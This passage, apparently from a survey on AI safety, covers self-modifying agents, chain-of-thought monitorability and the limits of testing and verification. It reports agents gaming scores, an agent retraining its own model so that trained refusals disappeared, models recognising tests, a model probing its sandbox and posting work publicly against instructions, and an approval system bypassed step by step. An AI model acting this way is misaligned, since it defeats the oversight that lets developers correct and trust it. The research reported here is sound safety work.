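Everything improved, but neither the self-trained model nor the coding agent with its memory returned to its original level of safety. The instruction about outside code had by far the largest effect. It gave the model no new knowledge, so the model must already have been able to recognise most of the malicious code but had not checked for it. Even with the instruction, it accepted nearly a third of the malicious samples. For tools that an agent writes itself, Shao and colleagues proposed scanning each new tool and having a second model review each reuse, but they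 did not test this.

### Two routes of drift

A second group found that a few rounds of experience can weaken habits that developers deliberately trained into a model. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in October 2025, describes two ways this can happen. An agent may find that breaking a trained rule earns more reward and break it more often, or it may see other agents benefit from breaking the rule and copy them. In the experiments, the agent's parameters never change. Its prompt contains a growing history of past decisions and rewards, so clearing that history would restore the original behaviour.

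They tested the first route with mathematics problems. An agent could work out an answer directly, which took 0.2 units off its score, or use a coding tool, which took off 0.7. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Because the tool takes off an extra 0.5 units, it is worth using on a hard problem if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. On an easy problem it would have to raise that chance by more than about 42 points, so the agent does well to skip it. The danger is that the agent gets into the habit of skipping the tool and does so on hard problems too.

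The researchers took Qwen3-4B, a small model, and also trained two versions of it to use the tool more. One learned from pairs of good and bad answers, and the other from reinforcement learning. They then gave each agent easy problems and tested it on hard ones, over five rounds:

| Model | Tool use at the start | After five rounds | Accuracy at the start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
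| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained on answer pairs | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

Both trained versions started out more accurate than the original and ended up less accurate. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss of the tool and partly to shallow habits picked up from easy problems. Loss of the tool can't be the whole explanation, because in the version trained on answer pairs, accuracy fell by almost ten points in the first round while tool use fell by less than one. The test also measures "alignment" only in a thin sense, since neglecting a calculator is a mistake but not unethical.

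For the second route, eight copies of Qwen3-8B each decided whether to join a scheme, and all could see the results of earlier rounds. Each member's capital grew by 20 per cent if enough agents joined and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did. An agent that stayed out kept what it had, so joining paid on average if success was more likely than not.

When success required four members, 76.8 per cent of the untrained agents joined. Training against collusion lowered this to 57.1 per cent with one method and 35.7 per cent with the other, but joining rose again over later rounds. In one run, five agents joined in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The scheme in that run was not obviously wrong, because joining meant sharing information. When success required six or eight members, early attempts failed and joining often fell almost to zero. The agents responded to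 what they saw succeed, which undid the training in the first setting and supported it in the second.

Training gave better protection in a third experiment, in which one group of agents was supposed to bargain a number up and another to bargain it down. Over six rounds, GPT-4.1-mini and the untrained Qwen3-4B increasingly broke their assigned roles, but the trained Qwen3-4B rarely did. This counts against the paper's more general claim that alignment erodes rapidly under self-evolution.

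How long an agent's drift lasts may depend on what its memory carries forward. In Vaid's experiments, the cheating mostly did not pass to a fresh agent that inherited only notes.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent that edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would change itself only after proving the change beneficial. The Darwin version uses a test score instead of a proof.

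The process starts with one simple agent in an archive. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts ten programming tasks, and goes on to larger sets if it does well. Any new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a later improvement may build on it. The agent changes only the code around its language model, such as its tools and workflow. The model itself, which is Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the rewriting, stays frozen.

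After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The gains carried over to models the process had not used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the original agent scored 19 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. This suggests that most of the improvement was real rather than specific to one test.

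But in a smaller experiment, meant to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools it had not used, one variant earned a perfect score without solving the problem. Another variant did reduce the false claims but scored 1.67 out of 2, so a process that picks parents by score would favour the variant that had not solved the problem. This kind of gaming was more common when the agent could see how the scoring worked.

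Zhang and colleagues ran everything in an isolated environment with time limits, recorded every change and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. However, the scores in the main experiments measured only programming ability. One improvement the agent found was to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. A similar workflow had reduced refusals in the AFlow test, but the programming scores don't measure whether refusals also fell here.

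Later systems can change more of themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure that maintains the archive and picks the next parent is fixed. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes a successor in which the part that writes the changes can also rewrite itself. The successor's score at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an established baseline.

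Other researchers have let models alter their own parameters. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a model writes its own training data and then trains on it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a more direct method from November, in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited some of them without training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Each session started from the original model, so the gains did not accumulate. No other group had yet replicated the work. The researchers want a person to approve every model made in this way.

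Fears of runaway improvement go well beyond these results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but it finds no proof of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Misevolution doesn't require runaway improvement, since the refund agent went wrong without becoming any more capable.

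### The agent that retrained its own model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 paper from the AI security company Irregular, describes a test in which nobody had set out to build a self-evolving agent. One open-weights model powered both an application that translated plain English into a query language and the coding agent that maintained the application. The query language, "kelp", was fictional, so the model had never seen it and the application initially scored zero.

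Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make sure the application handled their queries. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the model was one of Alibaba's Qwen series, and the prompt said the agent had full access to the system's command line. The prompt did not mention training. The agent identified the model as the source of the problem, retrained it and put the new version into service. The same model ran both the application and the agent, so the agent had also replaced the model that would power its own future instances.

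Retraining was a reasonable repair in some ways, since it is a standard way to teach a model an unfamiliar language and Irregular had supplied the parameters, training tools and means of deployment. The agent was less likely to propose retraining when it had an obvious way to fix the application's code instead. More capable models proposed retraining even without any hint in the task or the files, though they did not always manage to complete the update.

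A repair to one application changed every service that used the model. Irregular had planted six invented pieces of private information where they could enter the training data, and the retrained model could reproduce three of them: an access key, an email address and a home address. In another test, Irregular first trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional companies, then complained to the agent that the application refused too much. The agent retrained the model, which removed the refusal. An engineer who had agreed to have the application fixed might not have agreed to either change.

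### Would a rational agent protect its goals?

Steve Omohundro argued on theoretical grounds in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent agent would avoid such drift. He reasoned that an agent with a goal will want its future self to share that goal, because this makes the goal more likely to be achieved. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument mathematically and found the conditions under which it holds.

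Their agent has a utility function, which rates each step between 0 and 1, and it adds up future ratings with a discount factor γ, as reinforcement learning does with rewards. One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its own utility function with one that always gives 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and good chess earns an average of 0.5 per step, which makes continued play worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. What the agent does about the bug depends on how it values the change:

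- If it judges the future by the utility function it would have afterwards, the change is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and it makes the change.
- If it uses its present function but assumes it would keep playing as before, the change is worth 5, the same as continuing. It has no reason to avoid the change and may make it by accident.
- If it uses its present function and foresees that it would stop trying to win, the change is worth close to 0, and it leaves its goal alone.

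Everitt and colleagues proved that an optimal agent of the third kind would essentially never modify itself, even if it could make any change at any time. The ability to self-modify is therefore harmless only if the agent foresees what a change would do and judges the result by its current goal. The proof also assumes that the agent always chooses the best action, and that its utility function and beliefs about the world do not depend on the modifications.

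The systems in this section don't meet these conditions. The refund agent never decides whether an update is a good idea, because the update procedure stores each conversation automatically. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent proposes a change, but test scores determine which agents produce more descendants, and no step checks whether the parent would have approved of the new variant. If a variant has lost its parent's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the benchmark contains no such requests, the loss doesn't affect its score, so selection can preserve or even favour the variant.

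Irregular's agent comes closer to meeting the conditions, since it chose to retrain the model. To meet them, it would also have had to predict how the training would affect the rest of the model's behaviour, which Irregular says is difficult to determine even by examining the finished model. It is also unclear what the agent's "current goal" would be, because a language model has no explicit utility function, only tendencies left by training.

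The theorem does not cover drift through memory. Everitt and colleagues define a policy as a rule that takes the agent's entire history and gives its next action. By that definition, a program that learns from experience still follows one fixed policy, even if its behaviour changes completely. The refund agent and Han's mathematics agents could therefore count as never having modified themselves.

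A more capable agent might come closer to satisfying the theorem's conditions, but that would not necessarily make it safer. Under the theorem, an agent preserves whatever goal it already has. If training had given it the wrong goal, it would have the same reason to resist its developers' corrections as to avoid making harmful changes to itself.

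## Does the pursuit of efficiency make a system's reasoning harder to read?

An agent's actions often leave its goal unclear. If a coding agent rewrites a test, it may be correcting a faulty test or cheating, and its actions can look the same either way. Overseers therefore also read the agent's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face, later said that they had relied heavily on the chain of thought.

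Another model usually does most of the reading of a system's reasoning, and this monitoring is one safeguard among several. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes experiments in which GPT-4o effectively monitored a far more capable model. Reading the reasoning during training exposed reward hacks and bugs early enough for developers to fix them.

Models reason in readable language mainly because they first learn to predict human text. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning that led to them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this helps overseers, because a model can mention a plan in its reasoning without penalty even if the same plan would lower its reward in the answer. The reasoning may therefore be more candid, but this training also doesn't reward the model for keeping it in plain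 language.

### Charging by the word

Every token (a word or piece of a word) takes computing time, so developers have a reason to subtract a little reward for each one. Suppose the parcel company trains a model to answer scheduling questions with this objective:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0005 × number of tokens

A correct answer with a plain explanation of 800 tokens earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while a correct answer with 200 tokens of private shorthand earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Training therefore favours the shorthand, even at some loss of accuracy. If the plain version is always right, the shorthand earns more on average as long as it is wrong less than 30 per cent of the time.

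The formula has no term for whether anyone can follow the reasoning, but it does not favour obscurity, since a plain explanation of 200 tokens would also earn 0.9. If most of the original 800 tokens were repetition, the model could drop them and become easier to read. The danger begins when the repetition is gone and further savings have to come from steps that a reader needs. The company's staff-hours problem was similar, since working faster had no downside until the idle hours ran out.

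### Experiments with shorter reasoning

Experiments on length penalties have so far found less damage than this argument might suggest. In early 2026, Luc Feron and a co-author trained small models on mathematics problems and gave less reward for longer answers. Their reward, set out in *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL*, was

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z))

where accuracy is 1 or 0, z compares the answer's length with the average for correct attempts at the same problem, and σ turns that into a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.4, a correct answer earned between 0.6 and 1, so even the longest correct answer beat any wrong one. The parcel company's formula is harsher, because a correct answer of more than 2,000 tokens would earn less than a blank page.

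The two researchers then tested whether the models' reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reported what had influenced the answer. A model answered a multiple-choice question, then saw the same question with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. If it switched to the hinted answer, faithful reasoning should cite the hint as a reason. Models trained with the penalty cited the hint as a reason more often, and the more their reasoning had shrunk, the more faithful it was. The shift to shorter answers could account for at most about two-fifths of the improvement in the most heavily penalised model, and the researchers could not explain the rest.

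An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, had reported that faithfulness fell as the penalty rose. Its test searched the reasoning for words such as "professor", so a model could count as faithful by mentioning the hint and then claiming to ignore it. Feron and the co-author counted only reasoning that relied on the hint. When they applied this stricter measure to the earlier paper's models, faithfulness rose with the penalty there too.

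They did find that the penalty encouraged shortcuts. They gave one model a text of about 2,500 tokens with a single spelling mistake and asked it to count the errors. The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94 per cent of the time. After training with the penalty, it was right 84 per cent of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. Each version made 100 attempts, so chance could explain some of that drop, but telling the trained model to work step by step made it check word by word again.

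Other work also complicates the idea that training for efficiency makes reasoning harder to read. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers can by itself make reasoning easier to monitor. Allowing longer reasoning during training could reduce this gain, even when it improved performance. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in the leading models tested, but that monitors generally did better with longer reasoning.

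None of this tests the private shorthand directly. The hint experiment measured whether the models' reasoning, which was still in ordinary English, mentioned an influence, and its largest model had 8 billion parameters. Feron and the co-author may have removed only padding from the reasoning. They could not shorten it further without damaging the models' abilities, though they thought it would be possible with more effort.

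### The negotiating agents of 2017

The best-known case of machines drifting away from English comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), in which Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, described agents that bargained over a set of books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own private values for the items and tried to maximise the value of its share. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then practised with reinforcement learning, which included no length penalty. When the researchers let both agents' parameters change during this practice, the agents' language diverged from human language. In an exchange that newspapers later reprinted, one agent repeated "to me" several times in a row.

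The agents' reward depended only on the deal, and Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told the magazine Fast Company that they had no reward for keeping to English. The repetition also suggests that the drift had little to do with saving words, since the strange sentences were no shorter than normal ones. Removing a length penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the language will stay readable.

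The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they trained one agent against another that was fixed to imitate human speech. Their paper describes this as a technical choice. That summer, news outlets reported that Facebook had shut the agents down in alarm because they had invented a secret language. Batra publicly rejected this, pointing out that researchers change the settings of experiments all the time and that doing so is not the same as shutting down an AI. Yarats and Lewis later published more work on negotiating agents.

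### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

A model can also save words by doing more of its reasoning internally. A language model represents text as lists of numbers, called hidden states, and passes them through a stack of layers. After the last layer it picks one token, which it feeds back into the first layer to help produce the next. Korbak and colleagues point out that in this design, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the written tokens. The model must therefore write out some of its working on a task that needs enough consecutive steps.

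Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) argued in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* that it seems wasteful to force every step of reasoning into a single word. In their own model, a word can leave out a lot of information. The vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so one token carries at most 16 bits. The hidden state behind each token has 5,280 numbers, or about 84,000 bits at 16 bits each, though the model won't use all of that capacity.

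Their alternative, recurrent depth, sends the hidden state through the same layers repeatedly before the model picks a token:

s₁ = R(e, s₀), s₂ = R(e, s₁), s₃ = R(e, s₂), and so on

Here, e is the input text in numerical form, R is the repeated block of layers, and s₀ is a random starting state. The model has eight layers, four of which repeat. With 32 passes, the text goes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. Although the model has only 3.5 billion parameters, extra passes improved its scores on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically.

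The savings are mostly in memory and data. The model doesn't have to hold thousands of tokens of written reasoning in its context, and it can learn without specially written examples of reasoning. Because it has few parameters for the amount of calculation it does, the chips that train it also exchange less data. Each pass through the repeated layers still takes more calculation.

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) contrasts recurrent depth with Coconut, an earlier method that feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input instead of a word. *BDH-CQ* (2026) notes that numerical reasoning also lets one state carry several hypotheses at once. A parcel scheduler could compare three routes this way without naming any of them, and an overseer would see only the route it chose.

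Korbak and colleagues named such designs as a threat to readable reasoning in July 2025. Their paper, which has more than 40 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, states concerns and reports no new experiments. It argues that readable reasoning is a valuable opportunity for oversight that developers could easily lose. A model that reasons in numbers might not need to put any of its thoughts into words. The paper also warns that more reinforcement learning could pull reasoning away from English, and that a length penalty could make a model skip important steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, repeated the warning in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) and added commercial pressure as another threat.

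### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

To measure this, OpenAI has a second model, the monitor, judge the first model's behaviour. In one type of test, the evaluators add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the hint changed the answer. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of cases with nothing to flag that it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths when the monitor saw only the reasoning. Astra was also generally harder to monitor when the monitor saw everything,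 but easier when it saw only the actions.

Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, which often left out evidence the monitor needed and was more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer passages of equal length, the difference mostly disappeared, though it persisted in two tests. In one, on health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that appeared independent of that opinion. In a third test, on impossible coding tasks, the models' wording differed. Sol tended to describe a workaround as bypassing a rule, while Astra tended to call it an ordinary way of organising code. OpenAI does not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment.

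Reasoning could become shorter because of a length penalty, or because a more capable model needs to write down fewer steps. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models without any written reasoning. Tests by UK AISI suggest that it can do mathematics tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could this way, although some of the test questions may have been in its training data.

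The other suspected cause was the architecture. Earlier that week, the technology publication The Information had reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety researchers' alarm and OpenAI staff's reply that the report had exaggerated the danger. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that the depth of computation in its current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That difference is modest compared with the one in Geiping and colleagues' model, where repetition turns eight layers into 132.

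Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 warning, now works at OpenAI. He attributes the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to direct pressure on the reasoning. His paper counts rewards for shorter reasoning as direct supervision, so if he means the same by direct pressure, he is also ruling out a length penalty as the cause. In the system card, OpenAI makes a narrower claim, that it is "quite confident" the architecture did not cause Astra's large improvement at following instructions about how its reasoning should be worded. That improvement makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence, and OpenAI is still investigating what caused it.

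Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains the rest, which he calls "dark matter". Based on Astra's general ability, he would have expected it to complete mathematics tasks of five to nine minutes without written reasoning, but UK AISI estimated about 30 minutes. He also notes that OpenAI reported in March that reinforcement learning made models less able to control their reasoning, whereas Astra's control increased during training. He suspects the causes include recurrent depth, changes in the training data and accidental pressure on the reasoning.

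The gap he describes is a good reason to look for another cause, but it doesn't show what that cause is. He acknowledges that the 30-minute figure may be too high, and a trend drawn through a few earlier models is only approximate. Meanwhile, OpenAI is judging its own design choices from evidence that outsiders can't check. It could learn more by training two models that differ only in whether they have the repeated layers, and comparing their monitorability. Mowshowitz hopes that OpenAI is wrong about the cause. A company can remove a design feature, but if ability alone makes reasoning harder to monitor, each more capable model will make the problem worse.

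### What readable reasoning costs

The simplest remedy is to pay for more words. If the parcel company drops its length penalty, each answer takes 800 tokens instead of 200. At a million answers a day and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that costs an extra $6,000 a day. Guan and colleagues found that a developer can make a similar trade-off by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. This gives similar ability and better monitorability, but the total computing bill is higher.

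The company could instead keep the penalty and add a bonus for plain writing. The bonus would have to exceed 0.3 for the 800-token explanation to beat the shorthand. But somebody has to judge what counts as plain, so the bonus is another proxy. The model might learn to write explanations that satisfy the judge but have little to do with how it reached its answer. This is why Korbak and colleagues are wary of rewarding the reasoning directly.

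*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a training objective to avoid this. The objective is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The paper reports that its methods made the monitor significantly more accurate and prevented the model from learning to obscure its reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in deciding what to train and release. If reasoning becomes harder to read during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model and give up the ability it has gained since. They would allow a small loss of readability if it dramatically improved how the model behaves. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its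 models are safe. Mowshowitz objects that the promise is vague and wants the company to name the limit. He also doubts that recurrent depth will stay small if more of it works better, because competitors will be tempted to go further.

OpenAI is also studying ways to monitor hidden states directly, which would reduce the dependence on written reasoning. Its staff disagree about how much effort to put into keeping that reasoning legible in the meantime. Joshua Achiam argued that written reasoning was always too fragile to rely on for long-term safety and that insisting on legibility makes no sense. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that developers shouldn't break a useful tool before they have a replacement just because it will eventually fail.

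## How much can be predicted or proved before a system is used?

If a system's written reasoning is too short or unreliable to judge it by, its developers have to rely more on what it does in tests. Suppose the parcel company gives its scheduler 3,000 simulated deliveries, drawn independently of one another, and none goes wrong. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of such a clean record is

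(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

For p = 0.1 per cent, this comes to just under 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely, so the upper limit on the rate is about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a scheduler that fails about 1,000 times in a million deliveries. The company could probably accept that many late parcels, but not that many injured drivers.

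The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean trials. That is feasible for a scheduler that takes a second per delivery. For an agent that spends a week on each task, even 3,000 trials would take more than 57 years of running time, though a developer could run many at once.

The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 results come from only 25 scenarios, and the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 11 per cent even if none of the results is a failure.

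### When test results stop applying

These limits hold only if the tests resemble actual use and the system has not changed since.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of testing and those of use. Suppose hospital parcels make up one in 10,000 of the simulated deliveries, and the scheduler mishandles every one. A sample of 3,000 deliveries has a 74 per cent chance of containing no hospital parcels, so the company will probably see no failures. If it then opens in another city, where 5 per cent of parcels go to hospitals, the scheduler will fail 50,000 times in a million deliveries, fifty times the limit that was correctly calculated for the first city.

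Self-evolving agents violate the other condition because they change after testing. A test of Shao and colleagues' refund agent in its first 50 rounds, however thorough, would have measured a different agent from the one customers dealt with later. Strictly, the count of clean trials must restart from zero after every update, unless someone can show that the update does not change the tested behaviour.

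### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced how this ability grew in o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They studied a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. In tests for misbehaviour, the share of runs in which o3's reasoning identified the scenario as such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training had included no tests of that kind. Earlier work had shown that recognising the test changed how often o3 misbehaved.

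Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" for the wider habit of reasoning about how a scenario is graded or overseen. Metagaming also became more common, even in a test where the total length of the reasoning hardly changed. They suspect the habit helps earn reward in a wide range of tasks, in which case more training would tend to strengthen it.

If a model behaves well because it believes that someone is checking, a test measures only how it behaves under that belief. Even three million trials without a failure would then set no limit on how often it fails when it believes that nobody is checking. The experimenters' test failed in the same way with the self-copying programs, which stopped copying in the test environment without any reasoning.

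In several tests, o3 misbehaved at least as often as before while reasoning more about oversight, so the findings don't show that it was faking its good behaviour. Reasoning about oversight was also rare in actual use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations, and none of the confirmed cases showed that the model had identified the setting as actual use.

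The effect of safety training is harder to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of runs between the end of the ability training and o3's release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to be honest, or not to write down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell which.

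### The failures OpenAI's tests missed

Tests can also be too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave some of its staff access and monitored what happened. The model took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on OpenAI's internal Slack, but the contest rules asked for a public submission. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated environment, found one and submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

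OpenAI would have found no breach here with half-hour tests, however many it ran. Short tests can also easily miss a small risk that stays constant over time. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious failure in each hour of work, 3,000 one-hour tests will probably find nothing, but 1.7 per cent of week-long runs will fail.

In another case, OpenAI's approval system judged actions one at a time, and the model got past a security control through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

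OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer runs and began monitoring whole runs. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The replays are modest evidence, since the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing the second time. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

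Evaluations built from real incidents resemble real use more closely than invented ones do. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya warned in March that turning detected misbehaviour into tests, and then improving the model's scores on them, may favour models that are good at reasoning about oversight. OpenAI accepts that test conditions will never perfectly match use, and it treats a limited, monitored release as a further stage of testing. Such a release gives much better evidence about real use than a simulation can, but it reveals failures only after they have happened.

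### What nobody can decide about programs in general

A proof could avoid the problem of sampling because it covers every case. However, there is a well-known argument that no single method can prove what every program will do.

In 1936, Turing published a proof that no checker can always tell whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it won't. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so it could not always be right.

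A perfect safety checker is also impossible. Suppose that, for any program P, a new program runs P sealed off from everything else, then deletes the parcel company's customer records if P finishes. A checker that could always predict whether a program will delete the records could therefore also predict whether any program stops, which is impossible. Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result in 1953, now called Rice's theorem. If a property concerns what programs compute rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

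In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; final version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use this theory to argue that a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people, could not be strictly contained. They assume that such an agent would contain a program that includes every program a universal machine can run, and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. To contain the agent strictly, an overseer would have to simulate that program, which they consider impossible in theory and in practice.

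The theorems rule out a checker that gives the right answer about every possible program. But a designer needs an answer about only one program and can make it easy to check, for example by giving every loop a fixed limit so that the program always stops. The checker can also reject every program it can't decide about. It will then reject some harmless programs, but it need never approve a dangerous one.

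Engineers already work this way with ordinary software. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) cites a project by DARPA, the American defence research agency, that used formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system. When expert testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, these components held up.

A typical neural network is easier to check than an arbitrary program in one respect, because a single pass through it takes a fixed number of calculations and always ends. An agent built around the network can be as hard to check as an arbitrary program, because it runs the network repeatedly, keeps a memory, and may write and run programs of its own. A designer who wants an agent that can be checked has to restrict what it may write and run, which makes it less useful.

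Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could examine every state a machine can reach. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so the obstacle in practice is usually the amount of computation required. Alfonseca and colleagues' argument is a good reason not to build the most capable general system possible and hope for a perfect checker afterwards, but it doesn't show that a more restricted machine can't be contained.

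### Proving something about a neural network

To verify a neural network formally, an engineer states a range for each input and a condition that the output must meet. A program called a solver then tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every combination of input values in those ranges, or to find a counterexample, a combination for which it doesn't.

Suppose a tiny network tells the parcel company how many extra hours to allow for a route. Its inputs are the amount of traffic, t, and the amount of snow, s, each between 0 and 1. It calculates

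a = ReLU(t + s)

b = ReLU(t − s)

extra hours = a − b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest method of verification, interval arithmetic, carries the ranges through the network one step at a time. The sum t + s lies between 0 and 2, and so does a. The difference t − s lies between −1 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1. The lowest possible output is then 0 − 1 = −1 and the highest is 2 − 0 = 2.

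This proves that the network never adds more than two hours for any of the infinitely many combinations of traffic and snow. If the company wanted a maximum of 1.5 hours, the solver could show that the network exceeds it with the counterexample t = 1, s = 1, which adds two hours.

The company also wants to know that the network never gives a negative number of hours. Interval arithmetic can't settle this, because its lower limit is −1. But the limit comes from combining the lowest a with the highest b, and these can't occur together. For a to be 0, there must be no traffic, and for b to be 1, traffic must be at its maximum. The solver can fix this by splitting the problem in two:

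- If t is at least s, then b = t − s, and the output is (t + s) − (t − s) = 2s, which is never negative.
- If t is less than s, then b = 0, and the output is t + s, which is never negative either.

Together the two cases prove the property. But each ReLU whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce more than a thousand trillion. Good solvers avoid most of this work. They compute tighter limits by tracking how quantities such as a and b depend on the same inputs, and they split into cases only where those limits are still too loose.

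### What the solvers can handle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these solvers. VNN-COMP scheduled its 2026 edition for July, but the latest full report appears to be *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), which describes 25 sets of problems and seven ranked solvers. A solver earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and got nothing if it ran out of time. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines tight limits with splitting.

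The problems varied widely in size and subject:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator of road scenes | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
| Estimator of the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | The estimate stays in an expected range for given sensor readings |
| Planner for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | Any breach of the grid's limits stays within a tolerance |
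| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | A tiny change to the pixels does not change the label |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all of them do not change the label |

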